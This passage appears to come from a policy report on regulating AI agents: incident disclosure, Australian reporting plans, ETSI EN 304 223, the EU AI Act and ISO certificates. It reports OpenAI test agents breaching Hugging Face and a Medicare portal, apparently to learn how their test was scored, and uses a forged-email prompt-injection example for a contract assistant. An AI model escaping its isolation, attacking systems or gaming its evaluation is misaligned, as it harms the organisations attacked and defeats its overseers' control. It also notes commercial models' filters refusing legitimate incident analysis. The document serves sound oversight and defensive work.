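Most guidance in the earlier sections assumes that an organisation chose to use the agent. Zero trust's tenets do not cover the general public, and the NCCoE's project on agent identity excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Services Australia, for example, could not have given OpenAI's agent a SPIFFE name or turned on its OpenTelemetry traces.

The owner of an outside system sees a request's source address, its contents, and any credential attached to it. If an agent uses a real user's credential, the request looks like that user's. Hugging Face still reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

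Hugging Face used language models for this analysis and reports that it took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

Even so, the company could not establish who had sent the agents or why. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI supplied the sender's identity. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's transcripts to conclude that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. An organisation that knows only that an agent has taken its credentials has to prepare for theft, blackmail or sabotage.

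HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024 (RFC 9421), lets a program sign its web requests. In 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force started a working group on using such signatures to identify bots and agents to websites. If the requests to the Medicare portal had been signed this way, the portal could have logged a verified OpenAI signature with each one. Services Australia would then have known to contact OpenAI, provided someone had noticed the requests.

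Signatures would probably have helped Hugging Face less. The operator's software has to attach them, and OpenAI had no reason to give supposedly isolated agents a public identity. An agent that reaches the internet by an unintended route may also bypass the signing software. A website can therefore treat a valid signature as evidence of who sent a request, but it can't assume that unsigned requests come from people.

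### Telling the affected organisation

Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such intrusions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when the attack was already public. It waited at least 29 days to disclose the Medicare breach, which nobody outside the company knew about.

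In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

The Australian government plans to introduce mandatory AI safety reporting, but the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The review's third recommendation, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Press reports make the plan sound more settled than it is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, for example, says companies will have to report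 immediately when their models go rogue.

The Australian government expects to introduce AI legislation in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 should set out how companies notify the government of incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would reduce the incentive not to report. The government will also consider an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The Medicare breach broke no current law, according to HeadTopics, and the federal police have not opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime.

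It is still unclear how long companies will have to report incidents, and when that period starts matters as much as its length. If it began when a developer discovered an incident, even a 24-hour deadline would have removed only the last 29 days of the Medicare delay. OpenAI would still have gone up to 54 days without knowing what its agent had done. A developer that rarely reviewed its logs could comply while reporting almost nothing. To shorten the delay before discovery, the law would also have to require developers to review their agents' activity within a set time.

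UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists prompt notification of the government as one of six obligations under consideration. That would work for a breach of a government website, but a private company in Hugging Face's position would depend on officials to pass the warning on. To find the intrusion in its own logs, the company would need the times, source addresses and affected files before those logs expire. A company that keeps access logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries by the time a notice like OpenAI's arrived.

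## Auditable requirements: ETSI EN 304 223 and the EU AI Act

Reporting duties like those Australia is considering apply only after an agent has done something wrong. An auditor who inspects the contract assistant before anything goes wrong needs a requirement to check it against and evidence that it complies.

Suppose the firm tells its auditor that the assistant can't release a payment on the strength of a supplier's email. The auditor could test this by sending the assistant forged emails and counting the payments. If several hundred attempts all fail, emails of that kind rarely succeed, though a cleverer one might still work. She could also bypass the model and send the payment system the call that a hijacked assistant would write, with a valid token and a new account number. If the payment system holds every such payment until finance staff confirm the account, the wording of the email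 doesn't matter. The second test takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but the assistant can pass it only if the firm has put the check outside the model.

The instruments below differ in how much of this evidence she could demand.

### EN 304 223: origin and structure

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice and earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces ETSI's first version, a technical specification, to the UK's public consultation on the code.

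ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles in five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It assigns duties mainly to developers, system operators and data custodians (who control data permissions and integrity). A firm that builds the contract assistant and runs it for its own staff is both a developer and a system operator.

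The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 include a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 have only a "should", which marks a recommendation. The provisions that matter most for the assistant are these:

| Subject | Provision | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 5.1.2-6 | Shall | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and assess their risks |
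| Access control | 5.2.2-1 | Shall | Evaluate access control and identify measures to secure interfaces, models, data and pipelines |
| Attacks | 5.1.2-2 | Shall | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs |
| Data | 5.2.1-4 | Shall | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |
| Data | 5.2.1-4.1 | Shall | Check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model |
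| Testing | 5.2.5-2 | Shall | Test the system before deployment |
| Audit trail | 5.1.2-3 | Shall | Document the operation and management of models, data sets and prompts |
| Logging | 5.4.2-1 | Shall | Log system and user actions for compliance, investigations and repairs |
| Log analysis | 5.4.2-2 | Should | Analyse logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour |
| Monitoring | 5.4.2-3 and -4 | Should | Monitor internal states where useful, and performance over time |
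| Human oversight | 5.1.4-1 | Should | Build in the means for people to oversee the system |
| Human oversight | 5.1.4-3 | Shall | If oversight is a risk control, design, verify and maintain technical measures for it |

The recommendations are concentrated in human responsibility and monitoring, the areas where agents need the most attention. Only two of the nine provisions in these areas are requirements. A firm that logs every tool call but never reviews the log could still meet the mandatory provisions.

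### How the provisions apply to the assistant

The standard doesn't name AI agents or RAG. It mentions indirect prompt injection once, in the introduction, which imposes no requirements. But it defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which describes the forged email well. The auditor could therefore use 5.1.2-2 to ask how the assistant withstands such emails.

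Provision 5.1.2-6 is the closest the standard comes to regulating agents. It covers permissions on internal and external systems, so it applies to the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system. But releasing payments is part of the assistant's function, so the permission to do so satisfies the first half of the provision. The second half is more useful to the auditor, who can ask for the risk assessment and check whether it covers a supplier's email that changes an account number.

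If it does, another provision requires the operator to apply controls, but lets it consider their cost and its own risk tolerance. The firm could decide that a phone call for every new account is too expensive. The auditor would then have a documented decision, which is useful after a fraud, but the claim would be false.

The provisions on data have a narrower gap. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training data, so the definition doesn't cover a false price list in the contract store. The rule on matching a system's use to the sensitivity of its data also applies only to its training data. The general duty to protect sensitive data covers stored contracts, but it doesn't require the firm to check each user's permissions when the assistant retrieves a passage.

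The logging provision covers system actions, which clearly include tool calls but not the email in the prompt. The auditor could still argue that a log without the email can't support an investigation, which is one of the provision's stated purposes.

The "EN" designation does not give ETSI EN 304 223 legal force. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard's Estonian catalogue entry, lists no directive or regulation behind it, so a firm that conforms to the standard is not presumed to comply with the AI Act. Customers can still require conformity in their contracts, and a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess it.

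### When the AI Act covers an agent

The AI Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover both agents and RAG, but Articles 12, 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of these uses.

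The classification depends on what a system is for, and the ability to move money doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A system that scores job applicants' CVs, like the one in David C's example, is normally high-risk even if it can't send an email. The contract assistant is probably outside all three articles because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses.

The assistant would have a listed use if the firm also had it rate how well each clerk handled invoices or assess the creditworthiness of suppliers who are individuals. Some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work are exempt, but not if they profile people. Suppose the firm has the assistant rate its clerks.

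Articles 12, 14 and 15 govern how the provider designs the system. A firm that builds an assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if only its own staff use it. A firm that buys one is normally a deployer and has separate duties to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. Either can be fined for breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

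### Articles 12, 14 and 15

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant to the system's purpose.

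A regulator could reasonably find that a log without the supplier's email doesn't allow anyone to identify the risk. The firm could reply that it records every tool call, and Article 12 doesn't settle whether that is enough. A more specific standard, prEN 18229-1, is being drafted, and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as a logging standard associated with the AI Act. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would be long enough for a fraud discovered after two months.

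Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, resist the tendency to trust its output too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. But the firm would struggle to show effective oversight of instant payments without some check before the money leaves, because a stop button works too slowly and a reversal may be impossible. Records of changes Alice refused, and the screen that shows her the old and new account numbers, would be much stronger evidence of oversight than a list of 200 approvals.

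The cybersecurity duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does or how well it works. Whoever wrote the forged email is such a third party. The article also lists AI-specific attacks that the measures must address "where appropriate", including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the third-party rule and the item on inputs both seem to cover it.

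The Commission's page also has a short summary that uses "should" for some of these duties where the article uses "shall". The summary isn't binding, so an auditor should work from the article.

### The new dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Until December 2027, no regulator can fine a firm for an agent that falls short of Article 12, 14 or 15.

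For high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

This grace period suits a machine with a fixed design better than it suits an agent. The firm's model supplier may replace the model several times a year, and the firm may add a tool in an afternoon. Adding a tool that releases payments looks like a significant change. A new version of the same model is harder to classify, although it may respond quite differently to the same email.

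The Omnibus mentions agents in a list of codes that defines which systems a notified body (an outside assessor) is qualified to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but attaches no extra requirements to them. Among the uses in Annex III, the list currently applies only to biometric systems, so the provider of an assistant that rates clerks would carry out the assessment itself.

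### The standard for Article 15

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the cybersecurity standard that should eventually give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). The draft, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), dates from May 2026. DIN's German catalogue entry gives 15 July as the end of public comments, and CEN's entry lists the draft as not harmonised. The committee still has to deal with the comments and complete the standard, and the Commission has to cite it in the Official Journal. The legal duties start on the dates above even if these steps are unfinished.

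The draft addresses agents and RAG more directly than EN 304 223 does. It defines indirect prompt injection and lists documents, web content and retrieved information as places where the injected instructions can appear. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system uses for retrieval, so the false price list would count as poisoning. Its testing chapter has sections on adversarial tests, red teams (testers who play the attacker) and acceptance criteria.

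Two features of the draft of prEN 18282 could weaken it for the assistant. First, it covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws separately, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each, but it gives threats to generative models a single undivided section of about a page at most. Second, it leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which other standards cover. The firm's best defence is a conventional rule in the payment system, so the threat could come under prEN 18282 and the remedy under another standard. An assessor who looked at only one of these standards might never connect the threat with the remedy.

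Providers may also use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify this in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible because the problem has no complete technical solution, but the value of the result depends heavily on who reads the justification.

### What ISO certificates show

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working information security management system in the part of the organisation the certificate covers. The organisation assesses its risks, compares its controls with the standard's list of 93, and explains which ones it applies. The list includes access rights, separation of duties, logging and monitoring. The auditor examines samples, so a certified firm should be able to say who approved the contract assistant's account and when someone last reviewed it.

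The review conforms even if the finance manager makes a bad decision, such as confirming every quarter that the assistant may both change bank details and release payments. The firm may also have left the assistant out of the certificate's scope. A customer relying on the certificate should therefore ask for its scope and for the statement that lists the firm's controls.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. It requires risk and impact assessments, and its controls cover responsibilities, data provenance, operation and event logs. The organisation should keep event logs at least while the system is in use. Certification gives a customer more evidence of whether the organisation has considered the assistant's effects. But it covers the organisation's management system, not the assistant, and the standard doesn't specify what a log entry must contain or set a payment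 limit.

Both certificates typically last three years, with annual checks in between. The Model Context Protocol went through five versions in less than two.

ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats specific to AI, has the most relevant subject of the three. ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026) gives its publication date as 14 October 2026 and states that it aims to provide information about threats and ways to detect and mitigate them. It is guidance for choosing controls and sets no requirements for certification, so a firm can say that it used the standard, but an auditor can't certify the assistant against it.

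### Evidence for one claim

The table concerns the earlier claim that the assistant can't release a payment based on a supplier's email. The last column shows how the firm might satisfy an assessor even if the claim is false. The rows on the AI Act and the draft standard assume that the assistant is high-risk.

| Instrument | Evidence an assessor could request | How the firm might pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
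| EN 304 223 | Risk assessment of the payment permission, test results, logs of tool calls | Its tests contain no forged emails |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs from which someone can trace a risky payment | It logs the payment but not the email |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Proof that a person can notice, refuse and stop a payment | Alice sees a summary without the account number |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Measures against manipulated inputs, with technical documentation | Its filter blocks known wordings and misses new ones |
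| prEN 18282 (draft) | Analysis of threats and vulnerabilities, adversarial tests, acceptance criteria | It justifies a weaker alternative measure |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Access reviews and logging procedures within the certified scope | A manager has approved the excessive permission |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments, named responsibilities, event logs | Its assessment accepts the risk of forged emails |
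| ISO/IEC 27090 | None, because it is guidance | Not applicable |

The logs required by Article 12 only help people find out afterwards that the claim was false, so even perfect compliance can't make it true. Articles 14 and 15 bear on the claim directly. Of the voluntary instruments, EN 304 223 gives an auditor the best starting point, because she can combine its rules on permissions, attacks and testing to demand the two tests described at the start. But she would be relying on her own reading of it, and an auditor who knew less about agents might accept an ordinary penetration test. The dual approval that SP 800-53 offers as an option is easier to check, because the auditor only has to confirm that two people approved the payment.

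### General duties or specific tests

Supporters of general requirements can point out that Article 15 already applies to attacks its drafters never listed. If it had named the prompt injections of 2023, providers might have argued that later ones fell outside it. JRC (2023), a report from the European Commission's research service, adds that methods for securing AI models have limits, but a system may still comply if measures outside the model reduce the risk effectively. Holding payments to new accounts is one such measure.

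Specific tests also go out of date. A test of MCP's sessions would have become obsolete in July 2026, when the protocol removed sessions. Developers can tune an agent to pass a test that uses a published set of forged emails without making it much safer against other emails.

Critics reply that a requirement nobody can test consistently gives a buyer little information. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 itself. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient where people and AI work together, because serious failures often come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. A log of the bank-details fraud could list every tool call without showing whether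 Alice understood that she was supposed to check the account.

The JRC report also supports the critics, warning that some high-risk systems using emerging technologies may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement. A general duty should lead a provider to keep such a system off the market, but a provider who interprets the duty, chooses the tests and judges the results has a strong incentive to conclude that the system complies.

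The critics have the better argument about certificates and self-assessments, and the supporters have the better argument about the law. A court that examines one fraud in detail can decide whether the firm's measures were appropriate, but a customer who sees only a declaration of conformity can't. An experiment could test part of the disagreement. Several assessors could independently examine the same contract assistant against the same general requirement. If they reached the same verdict on the payment claim, the wording would be specific enough. If they split evenly, the critics would be right to give conformity little weight.

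ETSI can add tests to TS 104 216, its specification on assessing conformity, without reopening EN 304 223, which contains the duty. One such test could cover any system with permission to act on other systems. The assessor would plant instructions in the text that the system reads and change them for every assessment. The harmonised standard will be harder to keep current, because the Commission has to cite each new edition in the Official Journal before conformity with it carries any legal presumption.
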